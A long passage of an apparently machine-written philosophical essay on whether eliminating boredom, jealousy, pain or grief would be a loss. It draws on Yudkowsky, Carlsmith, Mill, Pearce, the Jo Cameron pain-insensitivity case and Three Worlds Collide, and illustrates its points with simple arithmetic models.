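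The first commenter on the post wondered whether only Yudkowsky wanted novelty for its own sake. Many people seem happy to succeed the same way every year, and they want a new car mainly to show their status. Another commenter compared people who can enjoy thousands of games of Mario Kart with those who must have the latest Final Fantasy. Somebody else replied that contented people's lives vary more than it seems from a distance, and that they would find a truly static world unbearable. That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, namely that almost everyone needs some novelty. People differ a great deal in how much they need and whether they care about learning from it.

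### Twelve hours and three goods

Whether losing one value is a disaster depends on how values combine, which some arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose that Ana has 12 hours a day to divide among love, discovery and play, and that each extra hour of any of them adds less than the hour before. We could take the square root of the hours she spends on each and add the results:

value = √love + √discovery + √play

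With four hours of each, she gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If she gives up play and spends six hours on each of the other two, she gets √6 + √6, or about 4.9, which is about 18% less.

Or we could multiply the hours together and take the cube root:

value = ∛(love × discovery × play)

Four hours each of love, discovery and play now gives the cube root of 4 × 4 × 4, which is 4. If she gives up play and spends six hours each on love and discovery, she gets the cube root of 6 × 6 × 0, which is 0.

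These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure the value of a life this way. But they show that two people could agree that love, discovery and play are all good and equally important, yet disagree greatly about how much is lost when one of them disappears.

The two formulas also give different answers about whether anything could make up for the loss. If values add, Ana could replace everything she lost with six more hours a day, because 18 hours split evenly between love and discovery gives 3 + 3 = 6. If values multiply, no number of extra hours would help. So we can test which formula is closer to the truth about some good by asking whether enough of other good things would ever make up for having none of it.

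Most goods seem to be ones that a life can lack and still have value. Someone deaf from birth may never have heard music, but it would be absurd to conclude that their life is worth nothing. Consciousness seems different. Yudkowsky imagines a future in which something without consciousness keeps making real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he isn't sure such a thing is possible. It is hard to believe that more discoveries would make up for the lack of consciousness. Perhaps most goods add to the total value and consciousness multiplies it, so that without consciousness the total is zero. This would fit his view that only some losses are ruinous.

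Whether losing boredom is a loss depends on whether repeating a good experience adds value. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind repeats one perfect day forever. If living through the same day again adds nothing, that mind's future is worth only one perfect day, a tiny fraction of what it could have had. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, would count a million repetitions as a million perfect days, because the mind enjoys the last as much as the first. The example shows what someone who values variety would lose, but it gives the hedonist no reason to value variety.

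Multiplication also gives silly results if we count goods too finely. If bowling were a separate good, anyone who never bowled would have a worthless life. The formula is plausible only for broad goods that nothing else can replace. Jealousy doesn't seem to be one of these, because Ben has never felt it and there is no sign that his life is worthless. At most, jealousy might be essential to the way Ana loves.

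The two formulas give closer results when a good becomes scarce than when it vanishes. Suppose Ana cuts play to an eighth of its former time, leaving half an hour, and divides the other eleven and a half hours equally between love and discovery. She loses about 8% of the value she started with if the goods add and about 36% if they multiply. This difference between scarcity and disappearance is a strong reason to choose a drug that weakens a feeling over one that removes it when she doesn't know how much depends on that feeling.

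### Would almost any mind get bored?

Yudkowsky's critics could argue that boredom is much less accidental than he thinks. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* treats it as a signal that helps manage a choice any adaptive organism faces, between exploiting an option it knows to be good and exploring others that might be better. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues similarly suggest that boredom is how it feels when the brain tracks opportunity costs, the value of whatever else it could be doing. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, propose that it signals we have left the best range of mental engagement. If any of these proposals is right, a mind without boredom would need some substitute for it, and minds that evolved elsewhere might well have something similar.

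Yudkowsky answers that exploring makes sense only while the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, as with the creature looking for food. Suppose Ana eats out every night and rates her usual restaurant 7 out of 10. A new one could be anything from 0 to 10, with every rating equally likely, so she should expect a 5, which is 2 points below her usual dinner. But it has a 30% chance of beating 7, by 1.5 points on average if it does, so trying it adds an average of 0.45 points to each later dinner. This makes up for the expected loss on the first evening if she has at least five later dinners. If her usual restaurant were a 9, she would need more than 80 later dinners.

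A diner who followed this rule would go back to her usual restaurant if she had only three evenings left in the city. Many people would want to try somewhere new, even though they would probably enjoy it less. Yudkowsky's example of a mind that would follow the rule is a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. It would search less for better methods as there was less left to discover.

So the research and Yudkowsky's claim can both be right. Nearly every mind may need to explore, while few would still want novelty once it stopped being useful. The exploration paper suggests that seeking information may have come to be valued for its own sake, through evolution or development, which is close to what he says about humans. The research also points to a practical harm that his examples leave out. A person without boredom might stay for thirty years in a job she should have left after two,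 besides losing something she values.

### People who already differ

If small differences in values can be so ruinous, it is odd that people get along as well as they do. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that some of his friends endorse the values in Yudkowsky's examples. They would be happy with a future that repeated the best experiences forever, or with one in which people lived in experience machines. Carlsmith remains friends with them even though, by Yudkowsky's standards, their ideals would destroy nearly everything worth having.

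Carlsmith looks for a general argument that slight differences in values should matter so much. The closest he finds is that two standards may agree in ordinary cases but lead to very different choices when somebody pursues one of them as far as possible. Suppose a counsellor judges couples by how rarely they quarrel. Among the couples she usually meets, those who quarrel less are probably happier. But if she searched the whole world for the couple who quarrelled least, she might find two people who hadn't spoken for decades. Carlsmith cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then go off in opposite directions. The theories all support giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, but they diverge in extreme cases.

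Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that any difference would be fatal. He mentions Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being "slightly different". Each leaves out a value entirely, whereas people who disagree usually give the same value more or less weight, and the half-hour of play shows how much that can matter.

Carlsmith also shows how far the argument would go if applied to people without limit. Everybody's ideals differ a little, so each of us would have to regard everyone else's perfect future as nearly worthless. We couldn't even trust ourselves next year, since reading a book or falling in love might change our values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, because he thinks a great many people with complete control of the future would do far better than a machine that made paperclips. One could hope that everyone would agree after enough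 reflection, but he calls this a convenient assumption that still needs a defence.

He thinks the balance of power between people better explains how they coexist. Shared values help, but we also live together peacefully because nobody can remake the whole world, so we never find out what our neighbours would do if they could. A reader of the essay added that living among people with different values isn't generally bad for us. If it were, population growth would make each of us worse off, and the reader doubted that anyone would be better off, in purely selfish terms, in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion.

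This explains why Ana could probably lose her boredom without ruining her life. Her employer would still change her shifts, and her friends would still drag her to new places. The mind Yudkowsky imagines can repeat one experience forever because it controls everything around it and nobody interrupts. But Ana relies on her friends to keep her safe, and if they had all taken the same drug, none of them would drag her anywhere.

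### Mill's experiments

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), treated the differences between people as a benefit, not just something to tolerate. Because nobody knows in advance which ways of life are best, he wanted people to be free to try "experiments of living" as long as they didn't harm others. He thought liberty gives a society as many possible sources of improvement as it has individuals. People also tend to notice the faults of their own type when they meet someone unlike them, and may see how to combine the advantages of both. Ana could show Ben how much being chosen can mean to someone, and learn from him that a dinner can have no further meaning.

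Mill gave another reason for variety that doesn't depend on anyone learning anything. People differ in what gives them pleasure and pain, so a life that suits one may crush another. He wrote that even a coat or a pair of boots is hard to fit unless it is made to measure or there is a whole warehouse to choose from. Ana might thrive with a man who wanted nobody else, while Ben might find such a man suffocating. If everyone felt the same way about love, one arrangement might suit them all, but while their feelings differ, a society needs several.

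He applied this to feelings as well as ways of life. Most people agree that our opinions should be our own, he wrote, but they treat strong desires of our own as a danger. He thought people act badly because their consciences are weak, not because their desires are strong. The sensitivity that makes someone's impulses powerful also produces "the most passionate love of virtue, and the sternest self-control". He complained that the approved character of his time was "to desire nothing strongly", and he would have recognised that ideal in much of the smoothing out of feelings.

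Mill gives little evidence that strong impulses and strong consciences have the same source. If they do, a drug for jealousy might also weaken Ana's loyalty, but otherwise it could remove only the jealousy. His history is also poor. He credits Europe's progress to its variety and claims that custom had brought the whole East to a standstill, which historians today would reject. His case is stronger where it relies on the simpler point that people can't compare ways of living that nobody tries.

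Mill accepts as much restraint as it takes to stop people from encroaching on the rights of others, so he does not protect every expression of a feeling. If Ana read her partner's letters or threatened his friend, Mill would let others stop her, which they could do without changing how she felt.

### When everyone takes the drug

Imagine a town of a thousand adults who all feel some jealousy. Ana is the first to take the drug that removes it. If she later wonders whether she gave up something important, she can ask any of the other 999 what they would miss. They still understand the old songs about jealousy, and someone will probably warn her if the Thursday dinners turn into an affair. The town has lost almost nothing. Now suppose that everyone except one old man has taken the drug, and then he takes it too. After that, nobody in the town knows at first hand what the songs are about. He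 made the same choice as Ana, but the town lost far more by it, much as a language dies only when its last speaker gives it up.

Variety also helps people notice mistakes. Suppose the drug dulls tenderness so gradually that nobody notices it in themselves. If only half the town has taken it, people can see the difference by comparing the two halves. But if everyone took it in the same month, they have nobody to compare themselves with and may put the change down to age. Mill noticed that the customs of his day allowed change "provided all change together", as with fashions in clothes. A town that replaced its feelings with the latest set every ten years would keep changing but never have much variety.

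Each person who takes the drug also makes refusing it a little harder for the rest, even if nobody means to pressure them. When 990 people have taken it, the ten who haven't will struggle to find partners who want to be anyone's only love, and their doctors may think they are ill. Mill thought that people who have gone without diversity for some time soon become unable to imagine it.

An obvious objection is that perhaps a thousand people each thought carefully about jealousy and decided to be rid of it. Nobody misses the variety that smallpox scars gave to human faces, and nobody thinks a few children should remain illiterate so that we can remember what illiteracy was like. If jealousy is mostly misery, its disappearance would be a success. And if the town asked the old man to stay jealous so that others could learn from him, it would be using him to preserve the feeling for their benefit.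 Mill would have to agree with much of this, because he defended people's right to run their own lives. He couldn't forbid Ana the drug merely because her neighbours had chosen it too.

The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that each person had a real choice and that the feeling was as bad as smallpox. The first people to take the drug know what they are giving up and can see how it affects one another. Those who come later may be choosing mainly between the drug and loneliness. A defender of variety can address this without forcing anyone to stay jealous. The town could introduce the drug slowly, track how people fare with and without it, and make sure that doctors don't treat refusal as a symptom.

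### A machine without a plug

In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger are concerned with cases where nobody can refuse. They start from Nozick's machine, which each person can choose whether to enter. In their version, the Experience Machine n.0, sensors and automated systems cover the whole Earth and give everybody as much happiness as possible at the lowest social cost. The decision is now whether to build the machine for everyone, rather than whether to plug yourself in.

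Such a system would have to shape people as well as their surroundings. Making decisions, learning and getting to know one another all take effort, so the system would reduce these activities wherever it could. It would also shape people's tastes, because the easiest way to make billions of people happy is probably to have them expect very little. Frischmann and Selinger concede that it might instead produce a world of happy sages. They object that in either case the system would decide what makes people happy, instead of people working it out for themselves.

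They think even a committed hedonist, who would gladly enter Nozick's experience machine, should hesitate to put everybody else in one. People have different and defensible ideas of a good life, and respecting this means building a world where they can pursue those ideas. In particular, people need to be able to switch such systems off.

When Frischmann and Selinger put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, he disagreed. He replied that if we could really achieve the greatest possible happiness for all sentient beings forever, it would be worth more than democracy, which he regards as a means to an end. Frischmann and Selinger take this seriously, given how much misery there is. They admit that choosing between their machine and the world exactly as it is would be very difficult, but they argue that we don't have to, because we could build much better worlds than either. This doesn't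 settle the disagreement, since Singer could still prefer the machine to the best of those worlds if it made everyone happier.

Even if most people said they wanted the machine built, that wouldn't settle the question for Frischmann and Selinger either. They point out that people's surroundings have already shaped what they want. They add that we only have reason to defer to people's choices if people can choose for themselves, and if they can, it would be wrong to deny later generations the same ability. This is a reply to a majority that wants to build the machine for everyone, but it has much less force against Ana, who would take a drug that affects only herself.

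If the drug works only on those who take it, the children of Ana's town will feel jealousy and can decide for themselves whether to keep it. They won't have that choice if their parents change what they inherit. Ana didn't choose to be born with a capacity for jealousy either, but she can feel it, dislike it and decide to get rid of it. A child who has never felt it has little idea what she would be asking for if she wanted it back. A second drug that restored the feeling would help, as long as someone could still explain why anyone would take it.

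## What painful feelings do, and whether something painless could do it

Anyone explaining to that child what she was missing would need to say what feelings like jealousy, fear and grief do for people. They might say that such feelings warn us of danger, that they are sometimes the correct response to what has happened, or that nobody can love anything without being open to them. A critic can challenge each of these answers by asking whether something painless could do the job as well.

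### Bliss in degrees

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks something painless could do what painful feelings do. His 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life. He wants "gradients" of well-being rather than the same bliss for everybody all the time. People would still feel better or worse depending on how things were going, but even their worst moments would feel good. People who hear his prediction tend to picture soma, the drug that keeps everyone docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, or one of Olds's rats at its lever. Pearce rejects both comparisons in *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*.

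Pearce grants that fear, anger and sadness carried information that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But he thinks shifts between better and worse feelings can carry the same information. If so, we could keep the shifts and move the whole range upwards. Suppose Ana's feelings run from −10 to +10. Holding a hot pan is −8, running her fingers under the tap afterwards is −1, and eating dinner is +6. If a genetic change added 15 to everything, these would become 7, 14 and 21. She would never feel bad, but putting the pan down and cooling her fingers would still make her feel 7 points better.

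The proposal looks weaker if there is a ceiling. Say no brain can feel better than +10, so the engineers have to squeeze Ana's old range into the space between +5 and +10:

new feeling = 7.5 + (old feeling ÷ 4)

The pan is now 5.5, the tap 7.25 and dinner 9. They are still in the same order, but the gap between the pan and the tap has shrunk from 7 points to 1.75. If Ana can't tell apart two feelings that differ by less than 2 points, she may keep holding the pan. Pearce therefore needs a range above zero with enough noticeable steps, and nobody knows whether a human brain could have one.

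He also claims that a higher hedonic set point can leave people's preferences as they are. Ana would still prefer nursing to accountancy, for example. In HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum posts, Pearce suggests that most people who think morality should satisfy preferences could therefore accept even a large shift upwards. He adds that the shift would have to be safe, intelligent and conservative, which he calls "a big 'if'". But some preferences are about feelings, which he doesn't discuss there. If Ana wants to be miserable at her mother's funeral, the change will frustrate that wish, even if she still has it.

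Pearce's ethics doesn't strictly require gradients. He is a negative utilitarian, roughly meaning that he puts reducing suffering before everything else, and he says in the same posts that negative utilitarians don't much mind what happens so long as nothing feels worse than neutral. Uniform bliss would meet that condition. His case for gradients depends more on what other people would accept, and on his hope that happier people would be kinder and more curious.

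### A warning you can switch off

In *Serious Stories*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky guesses that we could replace pain with an urge not to do certain things, which would lack pain's intolerable quality. He points out that an ideal decision-maker would make the same choices if we added a trillion to the value of every outcome, because only the differences between outcomes affect its choices. Humans are different because our brains have separate circuits for reward and punishment. Yudkowsky finds this reassuring, because if pain were merely the bottom of a single scale, removing it might make the mildest pleasure feel agonizing. He has never heard of people born without pain finding a lack of pleasure unbearable.

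The separate circuits are also a reason to doubt that a smaller pleasure would stop anyone as firmly as a pain does. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated people who had lost feeling in their hands and feet to leprosy, spent years trying to build a substitute for that feeling. According to his 1993 book, his team gave patients sensors that made a sound or turned on a light when they gripped something too hard. The patients noticed the signal and carried on. The team then tried electric shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling, but patients who wanted to finish a job switched the device off.

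Brand's patients understood the warnings, but they wanted to finish tightening the screw more than they wanted to protect a hand that didn't hurt. This is good evidence against replacing pain with a buzzer. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's proposal, because an urge is already a motive. However, an urge strong enough to stop Ana every time would presumably be unpleasant to resist, and it is hard to say how much that would differ from pain.

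On the other hand, much pain doesn't warn of any danger. Pearce mentions neuropathic pain, which comes from nerve damage and can be agonising without signalling any new threat. Fear also produces false alarms, and natural selection may have favoured them. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses 100 calories, and failing to run from a real predator does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, and at that threshold 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. Someone who lives in a town without predators could probably become much less fearful before missing a real danger.

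### Jo Cameron

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman who has lived with very little sense of pain. At 66 she had a thumb operation that normally hurts a good deal afterwards, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol, even once the nerve block had worn off, and rated her pain at 0 out of 10. The year before, surgeons had replaced her hip, which had degenerated badly but, she said, had never hurt. She had cut and burned herself many times, and often smelt her flesh burning before she noticed anything wrong. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow" in the mouth.

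The woman, Jo Cameron, has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the FAAH enzyme less active. This enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA nearby, including the start of a gene that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four people they compared her with, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and he is partly insensitive to pain.

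The first report left open how the deletion affected FAAH. In a 2022 preprint, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues reported that FAAH-OUT regulates the neighboring FAAH gene. Mikaeili and colleagues published the final paper, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, in *Brain* in 2023. The finding strengthens the link between her genes and her lack of pain. Her temperament is harder to explain, and AZoLifeSciences' *Research Uncovers the Biology Underpinning a Rare Genetic Mutation Linked to Painlessness* (2023) says only that the changes "may contribute" to her low anxiety and fear.

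At 70, Cameron scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She told the researchers that she never panics and hadn't panicked in a recent road accident. They found her talkative, happy and optimistic, and fit apart from her arthritis. She lives with her husband and has two grown-up children. She has long been forgetful, losing her keys and forgetting words mid-sentence. Until a few years before the first report, she had no idea that anything about her was unusual, and she said in a statement that she "just thought it was normal" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

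Cameron's case shows that someone can get through six decades, two marriages and a car crash with very little pain and fear, but it can't show how often things would turn out so well. Doctors found her because she had lived to 66 and needed an operation. James Cox, who co-led the work on Cameron, had earlier studied families in Pakistan with a different mutation that abolishes pain completely. The boy who first drew researchers' attention to these families performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on hot coals. He died just before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof. Pain might have helped Cameron too, by sending her to a doctor sooner about her hip.

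Her case also doesn't show that a drug could do for Ana what these genes did for Cameron. David Finn, who studies pain at the National University of Ireland, Galway, told the International Association for the Study of Pain that the report confirmed a lot of evidence from animals that losing FAAH reduces pain. But a drug that blocks the enzyme didn't relieve pain in people with knee arthritis, and another such drug caused neurological illness in a clinical trial. Habib and colleagues hope that drugs aimed at FAAH-OUT will do better. Cameron also had her whole life to learn to live without pain, whereas someone who took a pill at forty would still have the habits of a person who expects things to hurt.

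### Feelings that get something right

A widow who knows that her husband is dead learns nothing from her grief. If feelings only supplied information, she would have no reason to keep grieving once she had arranged the funeral. Many people would find it disturbing if she stopped then, probably because grief seems to be the correct response to a death, whether or not it is useful.

In their 2000 paper "The Moralistic Fallacy", the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson explain what makes a feeling correct. Like Nozick, they call a feeling fitting when it presents its object correctly, so fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous, and envy is fitting if the other person has something worth envying. A feeling can fail to fit in its shape, as when the dog is harmless, or in its size, as when someone is terrified of a dog that might nip. The fallacy is to infer that a feeling doesn't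 fit because it would be wrong or harmful to have it. D'Arms and Jacobson imagine a rich, generous friend who stops giving presents to anyone who seems envious. You then have an excellent reason not to envy him, but envy would still be fitting because his possessions are no less enviable.

People commit something like this fallacy when they tell a mourner that being sad won't bring anyone back. That's true, but it isn't why people grieve. Grief can ruin someone's sleep and work for a year, which is a good reason to want less of it, but not evidence that the mourner lost nothing precious. It's just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a widow should go on grieving because grief fits a death. A feeling can fit perfectly and still be terrible to have.

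Amia Srinivasan applied a similar distinction to anger in "The Aptness of Anger" (2018). On her account, anger is apt when someone has done wrong and the angry person is angry for that reason and in proportion to the wrong. Suppose the hospital where Ana works leaves her ward so short of nurses that a patient dies. Ana is furious, and her manager tells her, truthfully, that shouting about it will only get her moved to another ward. That may be a reason for Ana to control herself, but it doesn't affect whether the hospital did wrong.

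Srinivasan thinks that people in Ana's position often suffer a second injustice, because they have to choose between feeling what the situation deserves and looking after themselves. She calls this affective injustice. A drug that removed her anger would spare Ana the choice but leave the ward as short of nurses as before. Srinivasan also compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone can learn from an expert that a painting is beautiful without seeing its beauty, and can likewise accept that a policy is unjust without appreciating its injustice.

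A 2025 blog post, *Generalized Hangriness*, offers a more practical version of the idea that feelings can be right or wrong. It treats every emotion as containing a claim. People who are "hangry", or angry because they are hungry, feel that everyone around them is being stupid and inconsiderate, but the same behaviour seems less bad after a meal. When I am angry with someone for texting me repeatedly while I work, the claim is probably false if I never said I was busy, and probably true if I have told them many times. An emotion can be informative even when its claim is false, because hungry people really do need to eat, so we should ask what a feeling indicates apart from its claim.

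So whether a feeling is correct is a separate question from whether it is informative. Ana's hungry anger is mistaken, but it is a sign that her blood sugar is low. A painless signal could easily replace it, since a light that came on at those times would inform her better than a row with her partner. It is less obvious what could replace the widow's grief, which is correct but gives her no new information.

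One reader of the post objected that what people get angry about when they are hungry is often a real grievance that they suppress the rest of the time. Another pointed out that pleasant feelings mislead us too, and doubted that many people would give up happiness on the grounds that it was false. This is a fair challenge to anyone who checks only painful feelings for accuracy, since they may really be objecting to the pain. The post concedes that people may call someone "hangry" to dismiss a legitimate complaint. Eating something settles that question in about twenty minutes, but there is no such test for Ana's jealousy or a widow's grief.

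Pearce's own posts on HedWeb contain some of the best material for an argument against him on this point. He says that someone who enjoys another creature's panic has misrepresented it, because the brain's own opioids have made it seem pleasant. He adds that an electrode in the right place would make you find everything funny, even your own child drowning. But if a pleasant feeling can misrepresent a terrible event, so might the feelings of a widow whose range starts at +5. When the news of her husband's death takes her from 21 down to 6, she still feels good, although she feels worse than she ever has.

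Pearce could answer that the drop itself represents the loss. This is partly convincing, since the drop would rank her husband's death far below a broken cup or an ordinary dinner. But a grieving person feels that a death is bad, which is more than feeling that it is less good than dinner. If there is a real difference between feeling good and feeling bad, she seems to have wrongly placed the death among the good things. Someone who thinks only the size of the change matters will deny this, and it isn't clear what further evidence could settle the dispute.

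A simpler reply to the argument from correctness is that we don't have to feel everything that would fit. Well over a hundred thousand people die every day, and each death would make grief fitting for somebody. Nobody mourns them all or thinks they ought to. So the fact that a feeling is fitting gives us at most some reason to have it. The widow has much more reason to grieve for her husband than for a stranger, because she loved him. Fittingness alone doesn't explain this, since both deaths are real losses.

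### Better by the summer

Suppose Ana learns that, if she died in January, her partner would probably be close to his usual spirits by summer. She might be glad for him, and she might also be hurt. In "Love and Death" (2007), the philosopher Dan Moller argued that both reactions make sense. He drew on research by George Bonanno and other psychologists, who had found that bereaved people often recover much sooner than they expect. Bonanno's group followed about two hundred people from before the death of a husband or wife until eighteen months after it, and reported in 2002 that nearly half never became seriously depressed.

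Moller thought this was bad news for two reasons. It seems to show that we matter less to the people who love us than we had supposed. It also seems to cut survivors off from the truth about their own situation. Ten years after Ana's death, her partner's loss will be just as great as it was after ten days, but he will no longer be able to take it in. Moller thought our resilience is something to regret even though it does us a great deal of good, but he didn't conclude that people should try to stay miserable.

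The first of these worries assumes that we can measure how much someone mattered by how long others suffer without them. Bonanno's group found little sign that the people who coped well had been colder or had had worse marriages. They may have been better at living with a loss. Moller's second worry is harder to answer, but it applies to everybody who recovers, with or without a drug. If a natural recovery blinds Ana's partner to what he has lost, perhaps he should take something to keep his grief going. Hardly anyone would recommend this. Either most people think the benefits of recovering are worth some blindness, or they are attached to whatever amount of grief humans happen to have, as Bostrom and Ord would suspect.

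Other philosophers have defended painful feelings as part of caring about something. In "Meaningless Happiness and Meaningful Suffering" (2004), Troy Jollimore argues that happiness may be worth little when it is unconnected to what a person cares about, and that suffering may belong in a good life when it is connected. In *Dancing with the Devil*, Krista Thomason defends even the feelings people are most ashamed of, such as envy and spite. She thinks we treat them as weeds in a garden, to be pulled out so that nicer things can grow, when they are more like worms, which are unpleasant to look at but live in any healthy soil. In her view, we have bad feelings because we are attached to our lives, and they don't need to make us more productive or virtuous to be worth having.

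Thomason's comparison is appealing, but her claim about feelings needs a test, just as a gardener can test whether worms are good for the soil. We can test whether someone is attached to something by seeing what they would give up for it. A mother with Pearce's raised set point might be willing to run into a burning house for her son or leave her job to nurse him, and she might feel far less happy than usual if he died. It would be strange to say that she doesn't love him. If attachment mainly depends on what people would do and how much they would mind, it doesn't seem to require unpleasant feelings.

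Thomason might ask what this mother is like a week after the funeral. Grief lowers people's mood, but it also keeps bringing their minds back to the person who died and makes a good lunch seem unimportant. If the mother's thoughts kept returning to her son and she had no interest in lunch, she would be grieving in most of the ways that matter, and it would be hard to believe that she still felt good. If she enjoyed lunch very much, only slightly less than usual, people would begin to wonder whether she had loved him. So the defender of attachment has a reasonable case, but mainly against removing grief or making it trivial. People already vary a lot in how hard they grieve, which suggests that love can survive making grief somewhat milder.

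Guy Kahane's "Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills" (2011) distinguishes reasons to have a feeling from reasons to take a pill that changes it. A loss gives someone a reason to grieve, whereas reasons to take a pill depend on what it would do. A father who has just lost his wife may have good reason to grieve, but also have three small children to look after. He could take the pill for their sake without pretending that his grief is an illness or a mistake. The distinction can also count in favour of some pills, since someone who feels nothing at the birth of a longed-for child has a reason to feel joy, and a drug might help them feel it.

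### The Superhappies' offer

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* contains the best-known fictional offer to take human pain away. He wrote it to illustrate some points about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. In the story, a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and take days to die, and consider this noble. The Superhappies have eliminated their own suffering. They are honest, affectionate and far more powerful than humans, and they are horrified that human adults let their children feel pain. Akon, who commands the human ship, can't quite explain why doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger.

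The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before they became conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Superhappies would learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures, make art that humans liked and acquire a sense of humour, and they would give humans something to enhance love. Humans and Superhappies would also compensate the Babyeaters by producing extra infants and eating them before they became conscious. The Superhappies could impose these changes even if the others refused.

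Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In the "Normal Ending", Akon accepts the aliens' deal. A quarter of his crew kill themselves, and many parents on Earth kill their children and themselves before the aliens arrive. Akon pinches his arm to feel pain one last time and lives happily ever after. In the "True Ending", the officer who watches over the crew's sanity knocks Akon out before he can go through with the deal. The crew then blow up a star to break the only route to Earth, killing about fifteen billion people who live around it, and the rest of humanity stays as it was. The pilot's last message to the rest of humanity is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!"

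All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* says that one of the most common reactions to the story is to prefer the Normal Ending to the True one. Some readers couldn't see how keeping pain and embarrassment was worth fifteen billion lives. One argued that much of the horror at the offer was status quo bias, since people change enormously between the ages of five and twenty-five without thinking of it as a kind of death. The same reader saw nothing terrible in eating something that had never been conscious.

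A later discussion, *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, brought out the best argument for the aliens, which is that children never agreed to the adults' philosophy that pain is worth having. Akon may refuse an anaesthetic for himself because he values being fully human, but this doesn't obviously entitle him to refuse one for a screaming ten-year-old. One participant complained that the Superhappies were overriding adults' wishes, even though their excuse for interfering was that adults ignored children's wishes. The same participant saw that this complaint fails because the children hadn't agreed to the pain.

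Another participant described how meeting the Babyeaters had overwhelmed the Superhappies with other creatures' suffering. They regarded this kind of empathy as a fault and set about replacing it with a stronger but painless desire to help. A nurse who had made that change might well be a better nurse, since she would never burn out. But a patient might want sympathy as well as help, and it is hard to say whether she would feel any.

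Readers on the other side doubted that anybody could remove pain without changing the rest of a person. One thought that the result wouldn't be "humans minus suffering", because human values and brains are too tangled. Another suggested that the Superhappies should switch pain off by default but let people turn it back on. That would answer the complaint about children and let adults keep what they valued. The behavior of Brand's patients suggests that most people would leave pain off.

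The story is a poor test of whether pain is worth keeping because the offer comes with so many other conditions and consequences. A reader who thinks grief is very valuable could still choose the Normal Ending to save fifteen billion people. Someone who thinks pain is worthless could reject the deal because it came with a threat or because of the infants. We would learn more from people's answers if the Superhappies offered the change to Ana alone, let her say no, and didn't ask her to change her diet.

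### Broken legs, but not broken people

*Serious Stories*, published around the same time as the novella, is much more tentative than the True Ending. Yudkowsky begins with the puzzle that nobody wants to live in the utopias people write about, and that a story where everything goes right is almost unreadable. He thinks the best life and the best story are different things, so he doesn't conclude that we need disasters. Most people's lives don't seem emptier without the dangers found in stories. Great stories may be tragedies only because pain is so much easier to produce than pleasure. A novice can cause terrible pain with one kick, but Yudkowsky expects even a gifted expert would need hours to produce a pleasure as intense. If so, he suggests, we might do better to make stronger pleasures possible than to conclude that we need pain.

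He thinks Pearce is very probably right that abolishing suffering is feasible. But he is wary of deleting large parts of human nature, so he proposes a middle course he calls "the path of courage". We would get rid of the kind of pain that grinds people down and destroys their minds, and make people harder to damage. We would keep the pain that makes you take your finger out of the fire, the pain of having put a friend's finger there, and even the pain of breaking up with someone. These match the reasons for keeping painful feelings, since the first is a warning, the second is fitting guilt, and the third comes from attachment.

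The proposal has several advantages. A pain that destroys someone's mind is usually far stronger than any warning needs to be, and someone crushed by grief may be less able to think about the person they lost than someone who can bear it. The proposal would also let Ana's partner mourn her without falling apart. But the same event breaks one person and only saddens another, so we can't list the pains to remove and would have to strengthen people instead. It may be hard to tell whether a drug has made Ana's partner strong enough to bear her death or has made him mind it less, though one sign would be whether he still wanted to talk about her.

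Yudkowsky has never lived without pain, and he acknowledges that he may therefore prefer the path of courage only because it is the smaller change, or because he is afraid. He imagines a child who grows up in a world without cancer or slavery and so doesn't feel that the world has already changed enough. That child might want to abolish heartbreak next, seeing it as we see starvation. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether there would then be any point in delaying the last step.

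## Easing jealousy and mismatched desires between partners

Some people have already tried to get rid of their jealousy. In 2011 a blogger described how she had removed hers to get back together with a former boyfriend. Since their breakup he had become polyamorous, or open to several romantic relationships at once with everyone's knowledge. He had another girlfriend, who had other partners of her own. When he asked the blogger whether she might want to try again, she liked the idea but was used to monogamy. So she set out to change what she wanted, which some people call "polyhacking".

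Ana could try the same thing. She could also take a drug, if a suitable one existed, or replace her partner with somebody designed to please her.

### Taking a wish apart

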